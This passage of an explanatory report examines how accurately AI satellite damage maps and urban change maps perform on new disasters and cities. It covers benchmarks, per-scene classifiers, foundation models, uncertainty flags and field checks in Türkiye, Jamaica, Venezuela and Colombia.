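Chen and colleagues caution that two events are too few for a firm estimate. Some of the first-phase scores were probably inflated, because teams could submit up to 20 times a day and adjust their models to the hidden tiles. Even so, one team's own experiment also suggests that accuracy falls on new disasters. The runners-up scored 0.267 when they checked their model on familiar disasters and 0.148 when they held out whole events. The second figure was much closer to their final score of 0.181.

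On the new events, "damaged" was also the easiest damage class for every leading team. It had been by far the hardest when the runners-up tested on familiar disasters, with an average precision of 0.04 against 0.41 for "destroyed". One possible reason is that most buildings in the two test areas were damaged or destroyed, and the score for a class depends partly on how common it is.

The winners adapted their model to the new images without labels for them. Their software identified the type of disaster and then adjusted the thresholds to suit it. For a wildfire, it lowered the threshold for "destroyed" and raised the one for "damaged". It then mapped the new images, kept the most confident predictions that fitted the type of disaster, and retrained the model with those predictions as labels. Together with a step that merged several models, this raised the score from 0.110 to 0.182. No other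 ranked team scored above 0.1 on the wildfire.

An emergency service could do the same, since it always has the new images. But training a model on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes. If it labels intact grey concrete roofs as damaged with high confidence, the training may make it more likely to repeat that error. Labels from a person who has looked at the new scene avoid this problem, and even a few can help. According to Cioppa and colleagues, ChangeMamba's mean IoU on new disasters in BRIGHT rose from 39.4% to 43.2% when it was also trained on a very small number of labelled examples from the new event.

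### Training a small model on each new scene

HASTE, Microsoft's damage-mapping platform, trains a separate model for each new scene, using labels that an analyst has just made in that scene. The training examples therefore have the same roofs, light, sensor and type of damage as the rest of the image. Robinson and colleagues describe two ways of training such a model.

In the pixel-based method, the analyst draws polygons around examples of background, intact buildings and damaged buildings. The software labels a strip a few metres wide around each of these buildings as background, so that the model learns where buildings end. It then trains a U-Net whose first half has already learned general visual patterns from everyday photographs. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. The trained model maps the whole image, and the software calculates the damage fraction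 for each building footprint, as in the earlier house example.

Precise polygons take time, but an analyst can often see at a glance that a whole district is undamaged. HASTE can use a rough outline of such a district. During training, the model tries to minimise

loss = average error on the precisely labelled pixels + average predicted probability of damage in the undamaged district

If the model gives pixels in the district an average damage probability of 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 to the loss. Training pushes that average towards zero, which reduces false alarms.

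The second method works with whole buildings and trains no network at all. A pretrained vision model first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that describe texture, shape and colour in each small patch. The software averages the vectors inside each footprint, so that every building has one vector, x. The analyst clicks on some buildings and labels them as damaged or intact. A logistic regression, which is a very simple classifier, then gives each building a score:

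damage score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b is a constant. If w·x + b is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. The software chooses w and b to minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))) + 0.005 × |w|²

where y is 1 for a building labelled damaged and −1 for one labelled intact. The first part is large when the score contradicts the label. The second part penalises large weights, which keeps the classifier from reading too much into a handful of examples.

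All this runs in the analyst's web browser. It can start with three labelled buildings if they include both classes, and an ordinary laptop can score about 100,000 buildings per second. The analyst sees the effect of each new label almost at once and can add more labels where the map looks wrong.

Robinson and colleagues tested the second method on xBD, using only post-disaster images. They trained a separate classifier for each disaster on a random share of its labelled buildings and tested it on other scenes from the same disaster. For comparison, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on buildings from all the disasters together. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged across disasters.

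| Features or model | 1% of labels | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, large, trained on satellite images | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| DINOv3, small | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | – |
| MOSAIKS | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 0.77 | – | – | – | 0.88 |

With 1% of the labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best features scored 0.84 and the fine-tuned network scored 0.77. With 5%, the features matched the network trained on every label. A team with only hours to make a map would therefore have far fewer buildings to label.

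However, the headline result came from a different setup than HASTE's default. By default, HASTE uses MOSAIKS features, which are fast to compute but scored only 0.70 with 1% of the labels, below the fine-tuned network. The experiment also used the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each building's features, while the platform uses only the mean. An analyst who wants results like those in the top row has to choose different features, and may still not match them.

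The classifiers used better features than the ResNet-50, and each specialised in one disaster, whereas the ResNet-50 had to cover all of them. The experiment can't show how much of the gap between 0.84 and 0.77 comes from each advantage. It also doesn't test the classifiers on new disasters, as the BRIGHT Challenge does, because their training labels came from the same disaster they were tested on. HASTE works this way in practice, but the scores don't measure how accurately the classifiers would map a disaster before anyone has labelled it.

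Labelling can be harder in a real emergency than in the experiment. If 2% of buildings are damaged, a random sample of 60 would include no damaged buildings about 30% of the time. An analyst would look for damage instead and might find mainly the most obvious cases, leaving the model with few examples of partial damage. xBD's building footprints also line up with its images better than most footprints do in a real response. The experiment did not test the pixel-based method, which Microsoft has used in actual disasters.

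### Whether foundation models solve the problem

DINOv3 is a foundation model, a large network that is trained on a huge collection of images, usually without labels, and that researchers then adapt to particular tasks. Many foundation models for satellite images are trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Researchers hope that few places will differ much from the training images if those cover most of the world.

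Pretraining reduces the number of labelled images a model needs. Cioppa and colleagues report that Prithvi, a model from NASA and IBM, kept its IoU above 80% on a flood benchmark with 126 labelled images instead of 252. They also describe TerraMind, a 2025 model, as the first of its kind to beat U-Nets consistently across nine satellite datasets, by about one percentage point.

Recent results on held-out disasters are much less encouraging. Dietrich and colleagues compared two foundation models, Prithvi and DOFA, with their U-Net on xBD-S12. Prithvi's overall score fell from 0.76 on the usual split to 0.63 on held-out disasters, and DOFA's fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The U-Net's fell only to 0.71. The comparison somewhat favoured the U-Net, because the U-Net averaged three training runs and Prithvi received no radar data. The researchers also left the pretrained part of both foundation models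 unchanged, and adjusting it might have helped.

The choice of training disaster mattered more than the choice of model. When trained on one California wildfire and tested on another, all three models had damage scores between 0.82 and 0.90. When trained on Hurricane Michael and tested on Hurricane Matthew, none scored above 0.26, although here the foundation models were clearly better than the U-Net, which scored 0.06.

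Shibli and colleagues tested four foundation models, including DINOv3, Prithvi and TerraMind, by training a simple classifier on each model's features to tell whether an image tile contained any damaged building. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, on which random guessing scores 0.5. When tiles were split randomly between training and testing, the four models averaged 0.81 on the xBD dataset and 0.82 on BRIGHT. The averages fell to 0.64 and 0.57 when the test tiles came from disasters left out of training.

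A classifier that received only the number of buildings in each tile, and no image, scored 0.63 and 0.65 on the held-out disasters. Building count predicts damage because a tile counts as damaged if any building in it is damaged. If 5% of buildings are damaged at random, a tile with 10 buildings has a 40% chance of containing damage and a tile with 100 has a 99% chance. On BRIGHT, building count predicted damage better than the features of four large models did. Features from the image taken before the disaster, which can't show damage, did as well there as features from both images.

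This test was hard in some ways. The researchers shrank each tile to 224 pixels across, so a 12-metre house was about five pixels long, and they used radar images with models designed for other kinds of images. Reworking the features using only the training disasters raised the averages to at most 0.66 and 0.59. A fully adapted model working at full resolution might do better.

HASTE's results are easy to reconcile with these, although one test scored buildings and the other scored tiles. DINOv3's features contain a lot of information about damage, and a classifier needs only a few local labels to learn the boundary between damaged and intact buildings. A classifier trained on labels from other disasters often puts that boundary in the wrong place. Foundation models reduce the number of local labels a team needs, but on present evidence they don't remove the need for them.

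Two models appear to have succeeded without local labels, both on wildfires. The U-Net trained on xBD-S12 produced a map of the 2025 Palisades Fire that closely resembled the official one. GeBDA, the image-and-text model from Dietrich and colleagues, did the same for the 2023 Maui fires. Both comparisons were made by eye. The results agree with the scores above, in which accuracy carried over best for fire damage, but they are weak evidence of how the models would perform on earthquakes or hurricanes.

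### Warning that a scene is unfamiliar

If accuracy can't be guaranteed in advance, a model could at least flag scenes unlike its training data. Its confidence alone is a poor way to identify them. Lehmann and colleagues found that models became overconfident under simulated cloud, even as their accuracy collapsed.

*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of evidence, one of which comes from the place being mapped. The software looks up features such as elevation, slope and land cover, and ranks each value against those of the places in the model's pretraining data. There is reason for caution if a town is at a higher elevation than 99% of those places, or if the pretraining data include hardly any images from its region.

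Another comes from the model's internal features. The researchers sorted the pretraining images into 64 clusters with similar features. For a new image, the software finds the nearest cluster and calculates

unfamiliarity = distance to the cluster's centre ÷ average distance of the cluster's own images

A value of 1 is typical, and a value of 3 means the image lies three times as far out as usual. Storing 64 centres is enough, so users don't need the original images, which may number in the millions.

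The last kind of evidence is disagreement among several copies of the model trained separately. Suppose one copy gives a pixel a 90% chance of being flooded and another gives it 10%. Both are fairly sure, but they contradict each other, which suggests that their training didn't prepare them for this case. If both say 50%, they agree that the image is ambiguous, and more training may not help. The software measures the two situations separately, using the entropy of the predictions:

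disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy is 1 bit for a prediction of 50% and 0.47 bits for a prediction of 90% or 10%. The disagreement is therefore 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

A small decision tree, with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, then accepts or withholds the prediction. A user can read the tree to see why it withheld a map, for example because the terrain was steep and the features unfamiliar. The tree learns from images on which the model is known to have succeeded or failed. For floods and burn scars, an F1 score below 0.6 counted as a failure.

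In tests on burn scars, floods and landslides, combining the evidence lowered the failure rate among accepted predictions and worked better than the model's own uncertainty alone, but it left some areas without an automatic map. The flood model failed on 21% of its test images. If a decision tree set aside 30 of 100 such images and caught 15 of the 21 failures, 6 of the remaining 70 maps (about 9%) would be failures, and an analyst would have to read the other 30 images by eye.

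Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues did not test the method on damaged buildings, where the signs are much smaller than a flood or a burn scar. The tree was also trained on past failures, so it could miss a new kind. The map can be wrong even when the image looks entirely familiar. For example, a block of flats with a crushed ground floor and an intact roof resembles thousands of undamaged blocks in the training data, so none of the three kinds of evidence would give a warning.

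## How damage maps have performed in real disasters

Benchmarks include a label for every building, but in a real disaster a team usually has to release its map before anyone can check it on the ground, and often nobody checks it later. Microsoft's lab has mapped damage in 31 events since early 2023, according to Robinson and colleagues, and UN Global Pulse counts 11 uses of the UNOSAT system in nine countries. But in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, a 2025 paper on damage maps from drone images, Manzini, Perali and Murphy wrote that they knew of only two formally documented uses of satellite damage models in disasters, after the Rolling Fork tornado and the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye.

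The table lists the main maps from 2023 to 2026 with some public record, except Rolling Fork. The fourth column matters most because it shows what each result means.

| Map | Images and speed | Extent | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye earthquakes, 2023 (Microsoft and Google) | Sharp optical; Microsoft used images from the first three days | 492 health facilities in three cities | Image readings for 25 hospitals, ground reports for 13 dialysis centres | Recall 43% for both, specificity 94% and 97% |
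| Lahaina fire, 2023 (Microsoft) | Sharp optical; four hours after the images became available | About 1,700 buildings marked | Probably image readings | Recall 99%, precision 96% |
| Hurricane Melissa, 2025 (Microsoft) | Satellite and aerial | 2,300 km² | Image readings | Recall 76–96%, precision 71–91% |
| Hurricane Melissa, 2025 (UNOSAT) | Satellite | 3,776 km², 385,000 buildings | Analysts' maps made from images | Similarity 0.84–0.94 |
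| Venezuela earthquakes, 2026 (radar) | Sentinel-1, the next day | Whole affected region | No ground check | No accuracy figure |
| Venezuela earthquakes, 2026 (Microsoft) | Sharp optical, five scenes | 210 km², 72,000 buildings | Volunteers reading images, in places | No accuracy figure |
| Venezuela earthquakes, 2026 (Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team) | Sharp optical; first release after four days | Six areas, 220,000 buildings | Volunteers reading images, in places | No accuracy figure |
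| Colombia earthquake, 2026 (WFP) | Sentinel-1; under five hours' processing | 150,000 km², 2.1 million buildings | No published check | No accuracy figure |

### Two maps of the same Turkish cities

After the 2023 earthquakes, Microsoft and Google each mapped damage in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun. In *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) overlaid both maps on the locations of 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies.

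The maps describe damage in different ways, so the researchers had to convert both to a yes-or-no label for each building. Microsoft's map gives the fraction of each building's footprint that is damaged, and the researchers counted a building as damaged if that fraction was above 40%. Google's map represents each building by a point at its centre and predicts whether it has major damage or is destroyed. Google set a separate score threshold for each city, at the point where precision equalled recall against its analysts' labels.

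Microsoft's map marked 51 of the 492 facilities as damaged and Google's marked 21. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.32, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.46. The two maps matched for about 91% of facilities, but mainly because both left most of them unmarked. The published figures imply that the two maps together marked 59 different facilities, with only 13 marked on both. An aid agency's list of damaged facilities would therefore have depended heavily on which map it downloaded.

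Agreement was highest in Antakya, the most heavily damaged of the three cities, where kappa was 0.36. In İskenderun it was 0.05, little better than chance. Kappa tends to fall when damage is rare, so this difference may not be entirely due to the models.

The researchers could measure accuracy for only the 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, because they had no reference data for pharmacies. Seven of the 38 were damaged, and each map correctly marked three of them, a recall of 43%. Of the 31 undamaged facilities, Microsoft's map wrongly marked two as damaged and Google's wrongly marked one, which gives specificities of 94% and 97%.

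With so few damaged facilities, the 95% range for recall runs from 10% to 82%. The map could miss nearly all damage or find most of it.

The reference data also differed between the two types of facility. For the dialysis centres, the Turkish Nephrological Institute supplied reports from the ground. For the hospitals, two people looked at satellite images and agreed on a damage class. The percentages in the study imply these counts:

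| Damaged facilities found | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, judged from images | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Dialysis centres, from ground reports | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Robinson and colleagues describe the study as a validation against ground truth, but this is true only of the dialysis centres, where the maps did much worse than they did for hospitals. One possible reason is that some of the centres may have had damage that no satellite image showed. The EEFIT study of the same earthquakes found a similar contrast, with Microsoft's map agreeing much better with image analysts than with official records. Another possible reason is that hospitals are easier to map, because they are larger than dialysis centres and tend to stand apart from other buildings. Seven damaged facilities are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

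### Why the Turkish maps went wrong

To look for causes of error, Ramachandran and colleagues compared satellite images with both maps at all the hospitals and dialysis centres and 12 pharmacies, 50 facilities in total. Four of the errors came from problems matching facilities to buildings, not from damage. Three facility locations fell just outside a building, and in one small street several pharmacies were so close together that nobody could tell which building was which.

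At 13 facilities, Microsoft's building outlines merged several small buildings into one. For example, a collapsed pharmacy might cover 150 square metres of a 600-square-metre merged outline. Even if the model labels every pixel of the pharmacy as damaged, the damage fraction is only 25%, and the pharmacy counts as undamaged.

Google's map often had the opposite problem, with several points on one building, usually a large one. This happened at eight facilities. If one wing of a hospital collapses, the point on that wing can make the whole hospital count as damaged. The maps also disagree partly because they use different building layers. In the same small areas, Microsoft's data had an average of 36 buildings and Google's had 98.

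At 11 facilities, at least one model misjudged the damage itself. Six of these buildings looked completely destroyed, but one or both models failed to mark them as damaged. This is surprising because satellites show collapse better than other kinds of damage. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that differences in the source or date of the images may be partly responsible, and they recommend training the models on more examples of rubble. Robinson and colleagues attribute the low recall to the footprint step, which ignores rubble that has fallen outside a building's outline. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google's map had the same recall without using a damage fraction.

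### Averaging over small areas

Ramachandran and colleagues also tried a coarser approach. They divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, a few blocks each, and calculated the share of damaged buildings in every cell. They counted a facility as likely damaged if its cell was in the worst quarter of cells.

Microsoft's recall rose from 43% to 71% (five of the seven damaged facilities), and Google's rose to 57% (four of the seven). Specificity fell to 87% for Microsoft and 84% for Google. Microsoft's map found two more damaged facilities but also produced two more false alarms. Kappa rose slightly, to 0.38.

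The improvement is plausible because damage tends to cluster, and an average is less sensitive to a misplaced point or a merged outline. But it is based on one or two facilities per map, and the 95% ranges for recall are still very wide, at 29% to 96% for Microsoft and 18% to 90% for Google. The method also marks the worst quarter of cells regardless of how much damage there is, so it would mark neighbourhoods even in an almost undamaged city. A mark shows only that a hospital is in a badly damaged area, and the hospital itself may be intact.

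Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that the maps are not sensitive enough to replace inspections. Schroeder, one of the three researchers, is more hopeful about the future. He told Direct Relief, the medical aid organisation where he works, that if researchers can control these errors, they might assess a whole region's health facilities remotely within 42 to 78 hours.

### The Lahaina fire

Microsoft's map of Lahaina, a town on the Hawaiian island of Maui, has the best scores in the table. After the wildfire of August 2023, images from Planet's SkySat satellites became available at 9 am Pacific time, and Microsoft delivered its map by 1 pm. The map showed about 1,700 damaged buildings, of which at least 1,200 were destroyed. Robinson and colleagues report about 97% accuracy, 99% recall and 96% precision.

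They don't mention a field survey in Lahaina, so the scores probably measure agreement with people who judged the damage from the image, as HASTE's scores usually do. This is less of a problem for a fire than for an earthquake, because a burnt-down house is easy to see from above, though smoke or heat damage inside a standing house is still hidden.

The scores also come from a place where damage was common. The three percentages imply that roughly 60% of the checked buildings were damaged, though rounding makes this a loose estimate. If recall and specificity were the same in a suburb where 1% of houses had burnt, precision would probably be below 25%.

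### Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica

After Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025, Microsoft's lab mapped damage in four areas, using satellite images for Black River and Montego Bay and aerial photographs for the parishes of St. Elizabeth and Westmoreland. People then examined images of a sample of buildings in each area below. Robinson and colleagues give no precision or recall for Westmoreland.

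| Area | Images | Recall | Precision | Footprints hidden by cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | Satellite | 96% | 82% | 65,000 of 110,000 |
| Montego Bay | Satellite | 86% | 71% | 17,000 of 61,000 |
| St. Elizabeth | Aerial | 76% | 91% | not reported |

The recall figures cover only buildings visible in the satellite images. Cloud hid 59% of the building footprints in Black River and 28% in Montego Bay. If damage was as common under the cloud as elsewhere, the maps marked about 39% of all damaged buildings in Black River and about 62% in Montego Bay. So the Black River map probably located a smaller share of the damage, despite its higher recall. A rescue coordinator there would have needed radar, aircraft or people on the ground for most of the area.

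In both Jamaican areas mapped from satellite images, precision was lower than recall, which means the maps had more false alarms than misses. This differs from the Turkish study, from which Robinson and colleagues conclude that their maps are conservative, with few false alarms and many misses. The lab estimates that 62% of the assessed buildings in Black River and 49% in Montego Bay were damaged. Combined with the maps' scores, these estimates imply a specificity of about 66% in each place, meaning that the maps marked about a third of the undamaged buildings as damaged. The damage estimates are uncertain, and the true specificity in Black River could be anywhere from about 40% to 77%, but even 77% is far below the 94% in Türkiye.

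In St. Elizabeth, by contrast, the map had more misses than false alarms, possibly because the people checking it used aerial photographs. These are usually sharper than satellite images and could have shown slight damage that the model missed. The threshold may also have been different. Users can't assume that a map will overstate damage because an earlier one did.

### UNOSAT's similarity score

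UNOSAT mapped a larger part of Jamaica after the same hurricane. Its maps scored 0.84 to 0.94 for similarity to analysts' maps, above the 0.8 that UN Global Pulse treats as good enough for operational use.

The score is r², the square of the correlation between two maps. UN Global Pulse illustrates the score for St. Elizabeth, 0.91, with two maps of damage density across the parish, one from UNOSAT and Copernicus analysts and the other from the AI system. A high score means that the two maps show dense and sparse damage in largely the same places.

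A high correlation between AI and analyst counts doesn't show that the AI's totals are right. Suppose analysts count 100, 200, 300 and 400 damaged buildings in four districts and the AI counts 50, 100, 150 and 200. The r² is a perfect 1, although the AI has counted only half as many buildings. The r² would also be 1 if the AI marked the right number of buildings in each district but the wrong ones.

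Scores for areas also tend to be higher than scores for buildings. In the EEFIT study, the building-level correlation between Microsoft's map and Copernicus analysts was 0.62 (an r² of 0.38). The 0.62 and 0.91 figures come from different disasters and models, but they show why 0.91 is not the chance that a given house is labeled correctly.

The comparison also took into account that the system mainly detects severe damage and destruction, so the scores are of little use for judging its accuracy on homes with partial damage.

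UNOSAT's earlier tests did look at individual buildings. Bromley, Jauer and Matias compared AI-assisted maps with fully manual ones for nine disasters, including floods in Rwanda, a fire in Tunisia and a volcanic eruption in Tonga. The AI model reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more only when analysts gave it a large, well-balanced sample of damaged and undamaged buildings. The best models needed at least 500 examples of each. If 2% of buildings are damaged, an analyst picking at random would have to check about 25,000 to find 500 damaged ones, and some disaster areas don't have that many damaged buildings. UNOSAT uses a rough first AI map to speed up the search.

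An accuracy of 0.75 is also hard to interpret without knowing how common damage was in the test.

### The Venezuelan earthquakes

Maps of the damage from the Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026 gave very different totals. The most widely reported was a radar estimate of 58,870 buildings, which NASA released. CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026) reported that the earthquakes may have damaged or destroyed 58,000 buildings. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, the researchers who made the estimate, had called it preliminary and unverified on the ground, according to a news report republished by the disaster monitoring service RSOE EDIS. The same report cites a government count of 855 buildings at about that time. The gap is far too large to treat simply as error, because officials count buildings they know about and the radar map covered the whole region at once.

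The two optical maps are easier to compare. Microsoft's map covered about 72,000 buildings along the coast of La Guaira state, but cloud hid 3,000 of them. It marked 8,400 as damaged, or 12% of the visible buildings. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) mapped the three main towns on the same coast with a model trained on xBD. HOT's figures in *2026 Venezuela earthquake* add up to 6,741 damaged buildings out of 48,291, or 14%.

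These rates are close only if HOT's "minor damage" class counts as damage. Without it, HOT's rate is 3%. Microsoft's map has a single damaged class, so a user can't tell which of HOT's figures it should match.

In Caracas, HOT's model marked 13,827 of 157,252 buildings as damaged, 12,074 of them (87%) in the minor class, while the radar map showed no damage there. HOT warns that much of the damage in the capital was inside buildings or in weak ground floors, which an overhead image can't show, and calls its Caracas map a screening aid for human reviewers. If most of the real damage was invisible from above, many of the "minor" marks are probably false alarms, and the map may have missed many of the buildings that engineers would most want to find.

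Volunteers checked some of the areas the models had marked. Sharma's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that 600 people took part within four days. According to HOT's *Validated damage areas*, several volunteers looked at an image of each small area that HOT's or Microsoft's model had marked, and each chose "damaged" or "not sure". If more than half chose "damaged", HOT recorded the damage as confirmed.

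This procedure can add support to a correct mark, but it can't measure the map's accuracy. Volunteers saw only places that a model had already marked, so they couldn't find damage it had missed. They also couldn't answer "undamaged", so the results don't separate false alarms from unclear images. HOT left out the radar map because people can't confirm a radar change by eye. Sharma also cautions that many volunteers can be wrong together, and that remote checks are incomplete without field data.

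*Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), a report by the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS, compared the satellite estimates a week after the earthquakes. All of them showed La Guaira as the worst-hit state, but they differed on whether Caracas or Carabobo came second. ACAPS advises treating the figures as a range and putting more trust in results that several sources share. This is sensible for collapsed buildings but could mislead for crushed ground floors, where several overhead maps can match because they all miss the damage.

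Engineers had completed 58,219 building inspections by 14 August and given 34,115 of the buildings (59%) a green tag, according to CiudadCCS's *Comisión evaluadora ha revisado más de 58 mil estructuras tras sismos*. By 10 September the total had passed 63,000 (Márquez, 2026, *Evaluadas más de 63 mil edificaciones tras los terremotos en el país*). The August total is close to the radar estimate of 58,870 only by coincidence, since it counts all inspections, most of which ended in a green tag, while the radar estimate counts buildings marked as damaged. Nobody appears to have published a building-by-building comparison of the inspections with any of the AI maps.

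The closest thing to a field check is a revised estimate of debris. On 29 June, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used satellite images, AI and engineering assumptions to estimate 1.2 million tonnes of debris. By mid-July, sharper images and field visits had raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes, according to UNDP's *The power of data*. The first figure was clearly too low, but the revision doesn't show how much of the error came from missed buildings and how much from the assumptions about debris per building.

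### The Colombian earthquake

WFP's radar map of the August 2026 earthquake in Colombia covered by far the largest area in the table, but its results for single cities are more useful for judging it. In Pereira, the map classed 8,918 of 81,266 buildings (11%) as damaged, according to WFP's *Building Damage Assessment* (2026). WFP says the analysis helped teams decide where to send assessors first, but gives no precision, recall or comparison with inspections.

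Reports from Pereira can't supply the missing information. On 16 August, an engineers' association reported about 80 collapsed structures and said that only 10% of the city had been inspected (Lozano-Luna, *Pereira tendría 80 estructuras colapsadas y solo se ha revisado el 10%*, 2026). Three days later, the emergency command post reported 66 collapsed buildings and more than 35,000 affected homes (Semana, *Actualización de cifras en Pereira tras el terremoto*, 2026).

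The radar total of 8,918 lies between the two official figures and could be consistent with both, because a block of flats is one building but may contain 40 homes, and an "affected" home may have only cracked plaster. Even if the total is roughly right, many of the individual marks could be wrong. In the EEFIT study, a 30-metre radar map matched official damage records only weakly. WFP's method may be better, but WFP has published no evidence that it is.

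### Fires, storms and earthquakes

By published scores, the maps did best after a fire, less well after storms and worst after an earthquake. This order is plausible because more of the damage from fire and wind is visible from above. It also fits the results of tests on disasters left out of the training data, where accuracy carried over best for wildfires.

However, the maps were also checked in different ways. The Jamaican scores, and probably the Lahaina ones, come from comparisons with image readings, while the Turkish scores depend partly on ground reports. A field survey in Jamaica might have found homes with soaked interiors under intact roofs, which would have lowered recall there too. The only storm map scored against ground data is the one of Rolling Fork, where few of the severely damaged buildings were still standing. The Lahaina scores also cover only one fire. The ranking is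 probably right, but there isn't enough evidence yet to tell how large the differences are.

The scores also vary a lot within one type of disaster. Recall in Jamaica ranged from 76% to 96%, and in the Madagascan city of Toamasina it fell from 97% to 83% between two surveys after the same cyclone. Users therefore can't infer much about a map's accuracy in a particular town from the fact that it shows hurricane damage.

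There is better evidence that the maps can identify the worst-hit areas. The satellite sources in Venezuela agreed on La Guaira, and UNOSAT's density maps closely matched those of its analysts. In Türkiye, though, averaging over small areas raised the agreement between the two companies' maps only from 0.32 to 0.38, so the maps may be less reliable at the scale of a few blocks.

More field checks would resolve much of this uncertainty, but few map users seem to ask for them. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster practitioners to use their drone-based system, they asked whether its results would fit into their existing work. Only one question was about how the researchers had evaluated the model.

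Venezuela may offer the best chance to check damage maps thoroughly. Its engineers have inspected more than 63,000 buildings, compared with 13 dialysis centres in the Turkish study and 830 matched addresses in Rolling Fork. If the government released the location, date and tag of each inspection, researchers could match them to building footprints and calculate how many of the unsafe buildings each map had marked. They would need to know how the engineers chose which buildings to inspect, and to inspect a random sample of the rest. They could then estimate how many unsafe buildings with intact roofs the maps had missed, which no one has yet been able to do for a large earthquake.

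## How urban change maps have performed in planning and enforcement

City planners and tax officials rarely need a map within hours, so they have time to check it, and they can compare it with registers of known buildings. But cities change slowly, so false alarms can easily outnumber real changes.

Cities use change maps in three main ways, and a mark has different consequences in each.

| Use | What the map marks | Who checks it | What follows |
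|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring urban growth | Land where construction has started or finished | Researchers or planners, on a sample of places | An estimate of how much land has changed |
| Updating building and tax registers | Buildings or pools missing from the register | Tax or mapping staff | A new outline on the official map, a letter to the owner, possibly a tax bill |
| Finding unauthorised construction | New or enlarged buildings with no matching permit | Planning inspectors, on site | A permit application, a fine or a demolition order |

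### Urban growth around Washington and Baltimore

In *Leveraging the use of labeled benchmark datasets for urban area change mapping* (2022), researchers tested an urban growth map well outside its training area. They trained a network on the Onera Satellite Change Detection dataset (OSCD), which pairs Sentinel-2 images from 24 places around the world and labels the urban change between 2015 and 2018. They used 14 places for training and 10 for testing.

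Across the ten test places, the model averaged 58% precision and 48% recall, but results varied widely. Precision was 76% and recall 73% in Montpellier, compared with 5% and 7% in Valencia. Valencia had few changes, most of them too small to see at 10 metres per pixel. Faulty labels may also have lowered its scores, since the researchers found boats in the dataset labelled as urban change and new buildings with no label.

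The researchers then applied the model, without retraining it, to images of Washington, D.C., from April 2018 and August 2019. In an 18-by-18-kilometre square that they had fully labelled, 76% of the pixels that the map marked as changed had changed, but it marked only 31% of all the pixels that had changed. A planner relying on the ten-place averages would have expected more false alarms and far fewer misses.

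They also tried the post-classification approach, which labels the image from each date separately and then compares the labels. Although they had trained this classifier on Washington itself, its precision was 3%, and the published scores imply a recall of about 24%. It classified each pixel without using the surrounding ones, so small errors speckled the whole map.

The researchers estimated how much land had changed in a larger area around each city by checking 500 random points per area against very sharp images in Google Earth. They used 100 points on marked land, 100 close to it and 300 elsewhere. If they had only counted marked pixels, false alarms and misses would have distorted the total. The estimates were 10.9 square kilometres around Washington and 10.8 around Baltimore, a little under 1% of each area.

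The published margins of 4.3 square kilometres for Washington and 2.2 for Baltimore are one standard error, so the 95% ranges are much wider, at about 2.5 to 19.3 square kilometres for Washington and 6.5 to 15.1 for Baltimore. A planner can conclude that roughly 1% of the land changed in 16 months, but can't tell which area changed more.

A trend would be even harder to detect. If the researchers repeated the Washington estimate for the next 16 months with the same margin of error, the two results would have to differ by about 12 square kilometres, more than the entire first estimate, to show a clear change of pace. The margin is wide partly because the map missed so much. If the land far from any mark covers 1,000 square kilometres, each of the 300 check points there represents about 3.3 square kilometres, so finding one missed building site raises the total by nearly a third.

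Among the checked points, commercial buildings made up about half of the detected changes, homes about a quarter, and new or renovated schools 8% to 9%. Building change is a poor substitute for population figures. Baltimore's population fell by 1.5% between 2018 and 2019, while the map marked 1.3% of the city as changed. The 1.3% comes from a raw count of marked pixels and includes the map's errors.

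### Farmland and bare soil

Much urban growth happens at a city's edge, where buildings replace fields. Dry or bare soil there can look much like a building site.

*A practically feasible transfer learning method for deep-temporal urban change monitoring* (2023) describes how researchers applied an existing model to Liège, Belgium. Software had generated the labels for the model's original training, partly from an index of hard surfaces such as roofs and roads. The index also responds to dry soil, so the model had learned to mark some farmland as urban change.

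The researchers labelled 120 image tiles of Liège by hand and trained the model further on them. On the test tiles, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose at least fourfold. Part of the gain may come from a change in the task. The original model had learned to give higher scores to changes that lasted longer, while the new labels were yes or no. Models trained from scratch on the same local labels did worse than the retrained ones, so the original training still helped.

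Retraining didn't remove all the false alarms. A drought in the summer of 2018 dried out a field, and all three versions of the retrained model marked it as urban change. Cars coming and going in a car park, white roofs and solar panels also caused false alarms. Some of the counted false alarms may have been real changes, though, because the researchers labelled the tiles from a few sharp images and could have missed construction between the image dates.

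Hemmati, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Urban Expansion and Land-Use Change Detection Using Deep Learning Ensembles*, had similar trouble with abandoned fields and bare land around the Iranian cities of Mashhad and Maragheh. They trained their model on images from several seasons and used a vegetation index to filter out seasonal changes from farming. The model reached a precision of 60% and a recall of 72%. The training and test examples came from the same two cities, so the scores don't measure how well the model would work in other cities.

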